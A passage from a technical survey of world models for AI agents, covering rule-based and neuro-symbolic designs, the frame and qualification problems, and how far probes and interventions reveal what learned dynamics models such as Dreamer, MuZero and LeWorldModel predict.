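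**Rules that reweight predictions.** In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, the language model doesn't have to read the rules. It gives each candidate next state a probability pᵢ, and each rule gives the candidate a score eᵢⱼ. The system combines them as follows:

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ exp(γEᵢ), where Eᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ

The wⱼ are the rules' weights. The factor γ is 1 plus the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability among the candidates, so the rules have more influence when the language model gives some candidates much higher probabilities than others.

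Suppose the agent steps on the button, and the language model gives probability 0.9 to the door staying shut and 0.1 to it opening. Then γ is about 3.2. If rule 3 has weight 1 and gives the shut door a score of −1, the 0.9 drops to 0.04 and the system correctly predicts an open door. If the weight is 0.5, the 0.9 drops only to 0.18 and the system still wrongly predicts a shut door. An overseer who saw rule 3 in the list would also need to know its weight to tell which prediction the system would make.

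Adding rules to a prompt can have almost no effect on a small language model. Before any fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter model predicted the next page of a shopping website correctly 22.2% of the time without rules in its prompt and 22.1% with them. When the rules were used to adjust the probabilities directly, accuracy was 80.9%. Across three environments, an imitation of WALL-E 2.0's feedback averaged 49.0%, compared with 82.7% for direct reweighting. The imitation was not an exact reproduction, though, and larger models may respond more to feedback.

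These figures measure the model's predictions rather than the agent's actions. In another test, the world model simulated one step for each link the agent could click, and rules helped to filter and rank the results. A second language model received the top three as advice and made the final choice. Its average reward over 100 sessions rose from 0.2755 to 0.3276, while the same look-ahead without rules did not improve it. The rules therefore influenced behaviour somewhat, but the agent could still reject the advice.

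It's unclear whether this design belongs below WALL-E 2.0. Its rules always affect the prediction, whether or not a language model understands them. But the language model's probabilities can outweigh them, while WALL-E 2.0's rules determine the final prediction and can send an action back.

**Agents may ignore their own notes.** Many language-model agents write down lessons from past attempts and get them back in later prompts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether such agents use these notes. In four existing systems, they emptied the notes, corrupted parts of them, replaced them with strings of symbols, or swapped them for irrelevant remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." They also emptied, shuffled or swapped the recordings of past attempts that some agents received.

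Altering the recordings usually hurt performance badly, while altering the notes mostly made little difference. For example, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of a set of research questions correctly with its real notes and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. In one system that had notes but no recordings, removing the notes lowered the success rate, but replacing them with nonsense of the same length barely did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having a block of text there, whatever it contained.

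Zhao and colleagues suggest that the notes sometimes had no effect because they were often vague, the models focused more on the current attempt, and some tasks could be done without past experience. In other cases, an agent succeeded without the notes but failed with them, often because they distracted it from the task.

This is only indirect evidence about world models, because the notes were mostly advice such as "refine the search query". The experiments also mainly measured success, and an agent can change its actions without changing its success rate. The corrupted notes may have been a weak test, since the printed example is still largely legible, but the results with nonsense and irrelevant remarks are harder to dismiss.

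An agent may not use a world model even when it is accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of their environment, where the models could try out actions before taking them. The tasks included pushing boxes and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. GPT-5 used the copy at least once in 21% of tasks, GPT-4o in 18%, and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all.

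With access to the simulator, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Maverick, which used the simulator most often, dropped from 35% to 27%. Results were worse still when Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before acting. Agents misread the simulations or kept making new plans without making progress. GPT-5 did improve on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use a simulator better. The simulator was not a set of readable rules, but its predictions were perfect, so prediction errors can't explain the failures.

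### What stays unread in the most faithful design

Even when a planner consults only the rules, its behaviour also depends on the rewards. In the original two-room world, raising the penalty for a move from 1 point to 2 made the agent go past the lava under the same four rules. An overseer who hadn't seen the rewards couldn't have predicted this.

The planner's choice also depends on its search settings, such as how many moves ahead it searches. If the limit is seven moves, a search from the doorway reaches the goal by the short route but not by the long one, for which it counts only the penalties for moving. The planner therefore takes the short route, even though its rules are correct and complete.

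Shortcuts in the search can also hide danger. FF, the planner inside FF-Replan, guides its search with a simplified problem in which facts never stop being true, so an agent that enters lava is still intact. FF uses the simplified problem only to decide where to search first, but a reader of the rules wouldn't know about it.

An overseer can read every line of a program without learning why the language model that wrote it included that line and left out another. TheoryCoder's language model, for instance, writes its first program after at most ten random actions. It might leave out rule 2 because the agent had never been near the lava, or because its data included a slip that it treated as a glitch. The program would look the same in both cases, but more data could fix the first problem and might not fix the second.

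## What explicit rules leave out

A rule such as the one about slipping can be missing because the learner never saw a slip. Other gaps exist because some facts are awkward to write as rules, even for someone who knows them. Researchers ran into this problem as soon as they tried to describe actions in formal logic.

### Three problems in describing an action

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring in a formal language that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program can use only what follows from its statements.

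In the two-room world, the agent steps on the button and reaches the doorway two moves later. Rule 3 implies that the door opens, but none of the four rules implies that it is still open when the agent arrives. Someone could fix this by adding a statement that moving left doesn't shut the door, another that moving right doesn't, and so on. With 20 actions and 100 facts, this could take 2,000 statements. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem.

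Default persistence (the frame assumption of STRIPS) replaces separate statements about what each action leaves unchanged with a single assumption that anything not mentioned in a rule's effects stays the same. But the model then can't distinguish facts that don't change from facts whose changes nobody wrote a rule for. If a timer shuts the door after ten steps and no rule covers the timer, the model assigns probability 1 to the door being open. Adding a noise outcome lowers that probability by reserving some for unlisted changes.

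In models made of weighted laws, persistence can be a law, like OneLife's idle law for skeletons, and its learned weight reflects how reliably things stay put. This approach is more flexible, but its predictions are never quite certain. If the model gives an open door a 0.98 probability of staying open at each step, it predicts about an even chance that the door will shut within 34 steps, even if the real door never shuts.

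Default persistence also worsens the ramification problem, which is how to predict an action's indirect effects without listing them under every action that might cause them. Suppose the agent moves while carrying a box. The box's movement is an indirect effect of the agent's movement, but Rule 1 changes only the agent's position, so the model predicts that the box stays behind.

One solution is to define the box's position as the agent's position while the agent carries it, much as Nilsson and Fikes handled derived facts. Longer chains of effects are harder to handle. In the Python version, `press` runs before `burn`, so if the lava burnt through a rope and dropped a weight on the button, the door couldn't open in the same step.

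Learning from recordings also helps. Pasula and colleagues' learner builds outcomes from everything that changed, so it would include the box if the recordings showed the agent carrying one, and it could treat rarer side effects as noise. When laws are weighted, their weights determine how conflicts are resolved. Suppose one law gives a carried box a 0.95 chance of moving with the agent, while a general persistence law gives every box a 0.98 chance of staying. If both weights are 1, the combined model moves a carried box only 28% of the time. Raising the first law's weight to 2.1 increases this to 91% and doesn't affect boxes that aren't being carried. But a person or a learner still has to find the carrying law.

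The third problem, known as the qualification problem, is that almost any effect can fail for reasons nobody listed. McCarthy (1979) writes in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* that it arose immediately when he tried to represent common sense in logic. He illustrated such issues with the *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle, in which six people have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. The solver has to assume that the boat has oars and doesn't leak, though the puzzle mentions neither. Likewise, rule 3 holds only if the power is on, nothing has jammed the door and nobody has cut the wire, and this list could continue indefinitely.

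McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is to assume that the stated facts include all the relevant ones, and to withdraw the conclusion if another turns up. Noisy rules instead combine all the unlisted obstacles into one number, for example by saying that pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.98. The weights of laws work similarly, since a law that sometimes fails in the recordings has less influence. Both methods capture how often the button fails but not why, and the reason matters if the agent presses it again.

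### Hidden state

Suppose the power is off on 1% of runs and, when it's on, the button misfires on 1% of presses. The first press works 98% of the time, as the noisy rule predicts. The rule becomes inaccurate after a failure, because a failed press is evidence of a power cut, which would make the next press fail too.

| Failed presses so far | Probability that the power is off | Chance that the next press works |
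|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

The noisy rule predicts 98% in every row, so a planner that used it could keep pressing a dead button indefinitely.

The power is part of the state, but the agent can't observe it. Zhou and colleagues define the setting of WALL-E 2.0 this way, with a hidden state and text observations that may be partial or noisy. One way to plan in such a setting is to keep a belief, which gives a probability b(s) to each possible state. After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates it:

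b′(s′) ∝ p(o|s′) Σₛ p(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum predicts which states the world might be in now, and the factor p(o|s′) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. This formula gives the table's middle column. Exact beliefs quickly become too large, though, since 20 hidden true-or-false facts have about a million combinations.

The other option is memory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues let predictions depend on the whole history of observations and actions, so a law could predict that a button that has failed twice will fail again. Such a law is short and readable, but it wouldn't help the agent if the first sign of a power cut were a dark ceiling lamp. A belief about whether the power is on would cover both the failed presses and the lamp. An overseer would then need to see the belief as well as the rules, because the same rules lead to pressing again in one row of the table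 and giving up in another.

### Outcomes that occur together

A combined model of many laws also needs a way to keep its calculations manageable. A state with 100 true-or-false attributes has about 10³⁰ possible successors, and the model would have to add up scores for all of them to turn the scores into probabilities. Treating the attributes as independent, as OneLife does, avoids this:

p(s′|s,a) = ∏ₖ p(oₖ|s,a)

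Here oₖ is the next value of attribute k. The model now needs only 100 small sums, each over two values.

Suppose the right-hand room has two doors, and the button opens both through one circuit that fails one time in ten, so either both doors open or neither does. Each door has its own law, which correctly predicts that the door opens with probability 0.9.

| Result | True probability | Two independent laws | The same, with a ban on mixed results |
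|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors open | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.988 |
| One door open | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both doors shut | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The combined model underestimates the risk of being shut out by a factor of ten. An overseer who checked each law against the recordings would find no errors, because each law is exactly right about its own door. A hard constraint like those in PoE-World could exclude the impossible mixed results, but the risk estimate would hardly improve (see the last column).

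It is better to add the circuit to the state and use a law to determine, one step before the doors respond, whether the circuit works. The doors are then independent given the circuit's condition, but someone has to notice that they have a common cause.

### Continuous motion and contact

In the grid, the agent jumps from cell to cell. A real robot slides, and its rule is an equation with numbers in it. For instance, suppose a push gives the robot a speed of 1 metre per step and friction removes a fraction f of its speed each step:

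xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ  and  vₜ₊₁ = (1 − f)vₜ

These two lines are as readable as rule 1. The robot travels 1/f metres in total, which is 2 metres if f is 0.5 and 2.08 metres if f is 0.48. If the lava starts 2.05 metres away, the robot survives with the first value but not the second, and nobody can tell from the equation which value is right.

Contact is harder because the equation itself changes when the robot hits a wall or slides onto ice. *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernández Cano, Perroni-Scharf et al., 2025) presents SWMPO, a system that first trains neural networks on old data to predict motion in each mode, such as water or land. It then collects data in a new environment and builds a finite-state machine, a diagram of modes and the switches between them. Finally, it uses the combined model to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

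SWMPO finds the modes without labels, from non-visual measurements. Hernández Cano and colleagues point out that earlier methods of building such machines for this purpose worked only in discrete spaces. The diagram shows when the robot passes from land to water, but not how it moves in water, which is encoded in a neural network. SWMPO matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations. Hernández Cano and colleagues list more realistic tests and explicit use of the diagram in training the policy as future work.

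Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, start from neural models that predict camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a vector z and applies learned dynamics, dyn, to get the next one. They call it physically interpretable if there is a mapping ν from z to physical variables, such as positions and velocities, for which

ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z))

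where dyn_phys is the true physics. In other words, predicting first and then converting to physical variables gives the same result as converting first and applying the physics. They propose four principles for getting there:

1. Divide the vector by function. A driving model might have one part for the car and its surroundings, one for the relative motion of other vehicles and one for everything else that matters.
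2. Make each part respond to the right changes. Dimming an image should change the part that describes appearance but not the part that describes physics.
3. Use whatever supervision exists, from exact labels to rough ranges or the assumption that paths are smooth.
4. Generate the output in separate parts, so that large predictions stay manageable and easier to verify.

Contact is again a problem for the third principle. One proposed penalty for jagged paths is Σ‖pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂‖², where p is position. It is zero for steady motion but positive when an object hits a wall, so on its own it would push the model to smooth out collisions.

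Language models that write simulators also do worse on continuous control. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of language-model agents on the 18 environments of Dainese and colleagues. One agent looks up missing details on the web, another writes the program, and two more test it. When the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, their programs predicted the next state with an accuracy of 0.92 in environments with a few discrete actions and 0.36 in those with continuous actions. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment, planners that used the programs scored 0.83 in the discrete environments and 0.31 in the continuous ones. The two groups of environments differ in other ways too, so continuity may not explain the whole gap. As the agents corrected their programs, mistakes of form disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were in the dynamics.

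### Other agents and appearances

OneLife's zombie law is short because a programmer gave the zombie a simple script. People's behavior is harder to describe. Suppose a guard in the two-room world shuts the door on 30% of trips. A rule with that probability would fit the recordings, but if the guard reacts to agents that hurry, the rule fails as soon as the planner finds a faster route. The guard might also learn from earlier trips or guess what the agent is planning. A longer rule could include each of these behaviors, but each also depends on things the agent can't observe.

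The research literature also has a gap in code-based models of social worlds, such as simulated users. Among the representative text-based world models that Li and colleagues classify, eight models of social worlds use ordinary language, three use structured records and none use executable code. They recommend code when the dynamics are fixed and can be specified precisely, and language models when predictions depend on broad knowledge of the world.

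Appearance is also hard to capture in rules, because even a modest camera image has 307,200 pixels (640 by 480), and most of them change when the robot turns its head. Computer games can produce images with code only because their programmers specified every shape, surface and light. App screens are an exception because code produces them in the first place. Li and colleagues describe Code2World, which predicts an app's next screenshot by writing HTML and rendering it.

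Most rule-based models therefore leave appearance out, and Peper and colleagues assign the leftover features to a part of the network that they don't expect anyone to interpret. Ignoring appearance is usually harmless, but a model trained to do so could miss a danger that looks like a minor visual detail, such as a crack in the floor or a thin haze of smoke.

### What rules can't express and what they express only at great length

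Some of these gaps come from the notation. A STRIPS operator, however long, can't represent a 5% chance that the agent slips. Some goals can't be expressed either. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses a test set of 90 goals in ordinary English, 45 of which PDDL can't express. The even split was deliberate, so it doesn't show how common such goals are.

Python has no such limit in principle, since a program can encode any dynamics that a computer can simulate. It could even contain a neural network, as a long list of weights and instructions for multiplying them, but that file would be unreadable. The practical limit for general-purpose code is therefore how long a program can get before people can no longer read it.

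A short program can describe a world only if the world is regular enough. A deterministic world with 100 states and four actions has 400 state-action pairs, each of which can lead to any of the 100 states, so there are 100⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible transition functions. With about 100 characters available, there are only about 10⁵⁹⁸ programs shorter than 300 characters, so fewer than one transition function in 10²⁰⁰ can have a program that short. Most have none much shorter than the full table. The two-room world is one of the rare exceptions because almost every cell follows the same rule.

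Real environments are far more regular than a random table, but they have many exceptions. PoE-World's model of a single Atari game exceeds 4,000 lines. Shortening such a model usually means leaving out detail. Rule 2, for example, replaces the agent's speed, its grip and the slope of the floor with one average, 0.05. This makes the rule easy to read, but it's accurate only while the average stays the same.

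### Where language models leave things out

Even when a short, correct model exists, the language model that writes it may omit part of it. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 101 planning domains. Each English description explains the predicates and roughly what each action is for, but not its preconditions or effects, so the language model has to infer these to write the PDDL. The scores below are F1 percentages that compare its preconditions and effects with those in a reference file. A correction is a chance to fix errors that a syntax checker reports.

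| Language model and method | Files that parse | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no corrections | 72.3% | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, three corrections | 89.1% | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two worked examples and three corrections | 88.1% | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, three corrections | 78.2% | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Agent2World | 93.1% | 63.7 | 68.2 |

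DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the 16 models that Hu and colleagues tested without examples. It scored 65.0 for preconditions, but files that don't parse seem to count as zero, so its score would be about 73 among the files that parsed. A file can also lose points if it means the same as the reference but is written differently. Still, most of the errors that Hu and colleagues examined by hand were omitted preconditions or effects, and scores rose when the description spelled these out.

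A second language model may not catch what generated rules leave out. When people and a language model separately checked the same rules for errors, their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) used newer language models and a different test, in which a planner finds a plan in the generated world model and the plan has to work in the real environment. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems. The better of two earlier rule-writing methods succeeded on 45.3%, and the same language model planning directly, without writing rules, succeeded on 74.5%. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects.

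In one of Laule and colleagues' domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, but the description doesn't mention that the arm can't pull out a ring from underneath another. PDDLCoder includes a reviewer, a language model that reads the description and the plan but not the PDDL. PDDLCoder solved 28 of 30 problems with the reviewer and 12 without it. The same language model solved 29 when it planned directly, so it could evidently produce plans that respected the constraint but often failed to write the constraint down. The researchers ran each problem only once, but the 17-problem gap between direct planning and PDDLCoder without the reviewer is unlikely to be chance.

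A working plan tests only the rules it relies on, and Laule and colleagues don't claim that their generated models are equivalent to the originals. They also leave probabilistic domains for future work, so their test couldn't reveal that a rule like rule 2 was missing.

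## Opaque learned dynamics models and what can be read from them

A neural network can learn friction, collisions and the look of a room from recordings, without anyone choosing predicates or writing preconditions, so it avoids many of the gaps that rules leave. But an overseer can't look up what the network predicts for a move beside lava, and has to run it on examples or study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

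The information in a network's activations depends on what the network had to predict during training. Dreamer's model had to reproduce the camera image, MuZero's had to predict only what matters for choosing good moves, and LeWorldModel's had to predict its own next vector.

### Dreamer redraws the image

Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the first Dreamer in 2020. In DreamerV3, from 2023, the latent state consists of a vector z for the current image and a running summary h of what came before.

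```
running summary          h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
z, given the image x     z_t ~ q(z | h_t, x_t)
z, without the image     z_t ~ p(z | h_t)
```

The first line is a recurrent network, which updates the summary after every action a. The second is the encoder. The third predicts z before the image arrives, so the model can run without new images, as a rollout requires. The sign ~ means the model draws z at random from a distribution, so one state can have several possible futures.

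The training loss sums the errors in reconstructing the image from the latent state, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues. It also penalises the gap between q and p, so that predictions made without the image come to resemble the encoder's output.

The policy then learns from imagined rollouts:

1. Start from the latent state of a recorded moment.
2. Let the policy choose an action, and use the first and third lines to get the next latent state.
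3. Repeat this for about 15 steps and add up the predicted rewards. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come.
4. Adjust the policy so that actions with high totals become more likely.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel* that agents of this kind run the finished policy directly instead of planning with the model. This weakens the link between model and behaviour. If an overseer found that the model underestimated the risk of slipping and somehow corrected it, the policy could keep taking the short route until it had been trained on new rollouts.

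Dreamer's decoder can turn an imagined state back into a picture, so people can watch a rollout. But each rollout shows only one sequence of actions, and the pictures may leave out small objects. An object of 2 by 2 pixels makes up about 0.1% of a 64 by 64 image, so omitting it adds very little to the model's reconstruction error.

### MuZero predicts only reward, value and policy

Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero for Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. One network turns recent observations into a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and the reward. A third takes a latent state and returns a policy (how promising each action looks) and a value (the total reward expected from that state). MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search on this model to pick the actions with the best long-run consequences, as Bush, Chung and colleagues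 (2025) describe in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

During training, the model starts from a recorded position and follows the recorded actions for K steps. In outline, its loss is

L = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ),  k = 0, …, K

The model is trained so that its predicted reward matches the recorded reward, its predicted value matches an estimate of the reward that followed, and its policy matches how often the search tried each action. The loss does not compare the latent state with the true state of the world, so two situations that call for the same actions and lead to the same rewards can have the same latent vector.

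Suppose a vase stands on the detour in the two-room world, and breaking it changes neither the rewards nor the route. MuZero's training does not require its model to represent whether the vase is whole. An overseer might therefore be unable to predict from the model whether the agent will break the vase, even if the agent plays perfectly. This kind of model can leave out side effects that the designers forgot to penalise.

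### LeWorldModel predicts its own next vector

LeWorldModel belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures. Its encoder turns an image into a vector z of 192 numbers, and its predictor takes z and an action and predicts the next vector, ẑ. There is no decoder in the training loop and no reward, only recordings of images and actions. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

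The first term is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the encoding of the actual next image. Minimising this term alone can cause collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same vector, so the prediction is always right but useless. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the vectors, Z, to spread out in a normal distribution. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look normally distributed.

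To plan, the agent encodes its current image and an image of the goal as vectors. It tries random action sequences in the model, keeps those whose predicted end states are closest to the goal's vector, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats. It carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and then plans again.

The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report that it planned up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, a model built on a large pretrained vision network. It also beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position, but did worse in the simplest of the four test environments. They acknowledge that it can plan only over short horizons.

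The squared error also causes trouble on a slippery floor, where a move can have two outcomes. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then the average of the two outcome vectors, weighted by probability. For a move beside lava, that is 95% of "one cell to the right" and 5% of "in the lava", a blend that matches no real situation. The planner's squared distance measure then understates the risk. On the short route past three cells of lava, the agent has a 14% chance of being destroyed, but the squared distance from the goal to an ideal blended prediction would be only 2% (0.14²) of the squared distance from the goal to the lava. Dreamer avoids this particular problem by drawing outcomes at random.

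Other recent systems are built for richer worlds. DreamerV4 (2025) models games such as Minecraft and trains its policy inside that model, while Genie and HunyuanWorld generate new environments that a user can act in. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied smaller networks.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged, to predict a fact such as whether the door is open. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

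lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ a list of weights. The answer with the highest score wins. Researchers keep probes small because a powerful one could work out the answer for itself from raw information in the activations.

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task. A linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the agent's true position, 0.99 with the block's position and 0.90 with the block's angle. Using a small neural network as the probe raised the correlation for the angle to 0.99, so the vector did encode the angle, but less directly than the positions.

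They also measured surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what it then observed. Surprise jumped when an object teleported, and the effect was statistically significant in all three environments. It rose less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour. An overseer could use surprise as an alarm, but it wouldn't identify what went wrong and might miss a danger that appears only as a change of colour.

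An intervention changes the network's activations to test whether its output depends on what a probe finds. One common method adds wₖ to g, which raises the score for answer k by wₖ · wₖ. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used both probes and interventions on IRIS and DIAMOND, world models trained on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the positions of objects and the game score, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly.

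### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, so nobody gave it a world model or trained it to predict the next state. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square of the board, and runs through all three layers three times before each move.

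For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the episode and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 weights, 32 for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never). Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Their predictions, when drawn on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, the paths matched its later actions more closely.

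Bush and colleagues then tried to steer the agent. They built levels with a short and a long solution, 200 in which the agent could take either of two paths and 200 in which it could push a box along either of two paths. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short path and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

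| Layer | Agent takes the long path | With control vectors | Box takes the long path | With control vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because changing the apparent plan changed what the agent did over a whole episode. But it shows only that the network stores a plan, which is closer to a policy than to a transition function.

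Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its 96 channels each hold one number per square. They inspected them all and found that 59 stored the planned paths, some for a single direction. Clearing the values in those 59 lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

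The weights between these channels contain something like rule 1 of the two-room world. If a square is active in a "push right" channel, the weights activate the square to its right, where the box would end up. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path and travel back along it, so that the agent can choose another path. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and multiplying these weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. This is good evidence that the explanation is right, since the researchers used it to predict the effect of this edit.

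The explanation also showed that earlier probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan without driving it. Using the probes to change the agent's next move worked 82.5% of the time for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. When the researchers instead edited the channels they had identified, the rates were 86.3% and 53.2%.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues describe what they found as part of a transition model. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also studied a small network for a game with simple, known rules, so they knew what to look for.

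### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Another way to study a network is to test whether its predictions are consistent with one another, without examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The transformers had to predict the next turn without the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

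Accuracy on the next turn is a poor test of whether the model has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. The two-room world has the same problem. In most of the left-hand room, the same next moves are possible whether the door is open or shut, and only a longer sequence of moves that ends in the doorway distinguishes the two states.

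They therefore used two tests based on longer sequences. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the transformer should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different states, and the transformer should find the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

| Routes used for training | Legal next turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
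|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and the true map would score 1 on the last two tests. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The faults also affected navigation. The shortest-path model gave valid directions on 99% of trips, but this fell to 66% when 1% of its turns were replaced with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability, and to 6% when 10% were replaced.

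This seems to show that a probe can succeed even when the world model is broken. But in a follow-up, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. At one layer, they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The activation pattern for an intersection also gave exactly the right set of legal turns in 99.4% of cases. When they injected the pattern for an intersection and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection strengthened the most for 76.6% of streets.

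They traced the errors to how the network keeps track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their patterns overlap. The average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is 48°, so a signal of strength 1 for one intersection also registers at about 0.67 for its nearest neighbour. Late in a long trip, the signal weakens and noise grows, and the network may favour a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

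The two results are compatible, since one concerns the map that the network's routes imply and the other concerns the map in its activations. An overseer needs to predict what the network will do, and the stored map isn't enough for that. In the test with long trips, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn, so someone who had extracted the correct map and assumed that the network would follow it would have been wrong about those rides. Also, the main analysis by Beckmann and colleagues concerns the random-walk model, which had done best in the original tests, so it doesn't show that the shortest-path models contain a good map.

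Later work by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network generalises from. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so the force didn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

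The transformer evidently did not use Newton's law as the basis for new tasks. This does not rule out some trace of the law in its activations, because further training on a small dataset might fail to use it.

### What a successful probe leaves unknown

Suppose a probe reads the positions of the agent and the lava from a latent model of the two-room world without a mistake. This shows that a simple classifier can extract the positions from the model's activations in situations like those in the test, but it doesn't show what the model predicts will happen next.

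Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave the planner the exact state but added noise to the predicted transitions. Probes recovered the current state perfectly at every noise level, but the reward fell.

They call a model faithful if it preserves the whole state and its predictions satisfy

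f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

where f is the true transition function, f̂ the learned one and r the step from a state to its latent vector. This resembles the condition of Peper and colleagues, but starts from the true state instead of the latent vector. To measure it, they let a model run for many steps and compared its vectors with encodings of what actually happened. DreamerV3 and another task-trained model, TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even when their rollouts were wrong after a few steps. LeWorldModel, which needs accurate rollouts to plan, didn't predict well enough to do the tasks. With images as input, all three models' predictions for the cart drifted from reality within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

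Probe scores also failed to separate good models from bad ones in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, a 2026 comparison of LeWorldModel and three modified versions on the block-pushing task. Linear probes for the state scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on all four, but the models' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

The rules as text would answer questions that neither a probe nor an intervention settles:

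| Question | Probe for the current state | Intervention on the lava's position | All four rules as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain the lava's position? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the position affect the agent's choices? | Unknown | Yes, in the cases tested | Only if the planner uses the rules |
| What is the predicted chance of a slip? | Unknown | Unknown | 5% |
| Does the model predict any other way for the agent to be destroyed? | Unknown | Unknown | No, only rule 4 destroys it |

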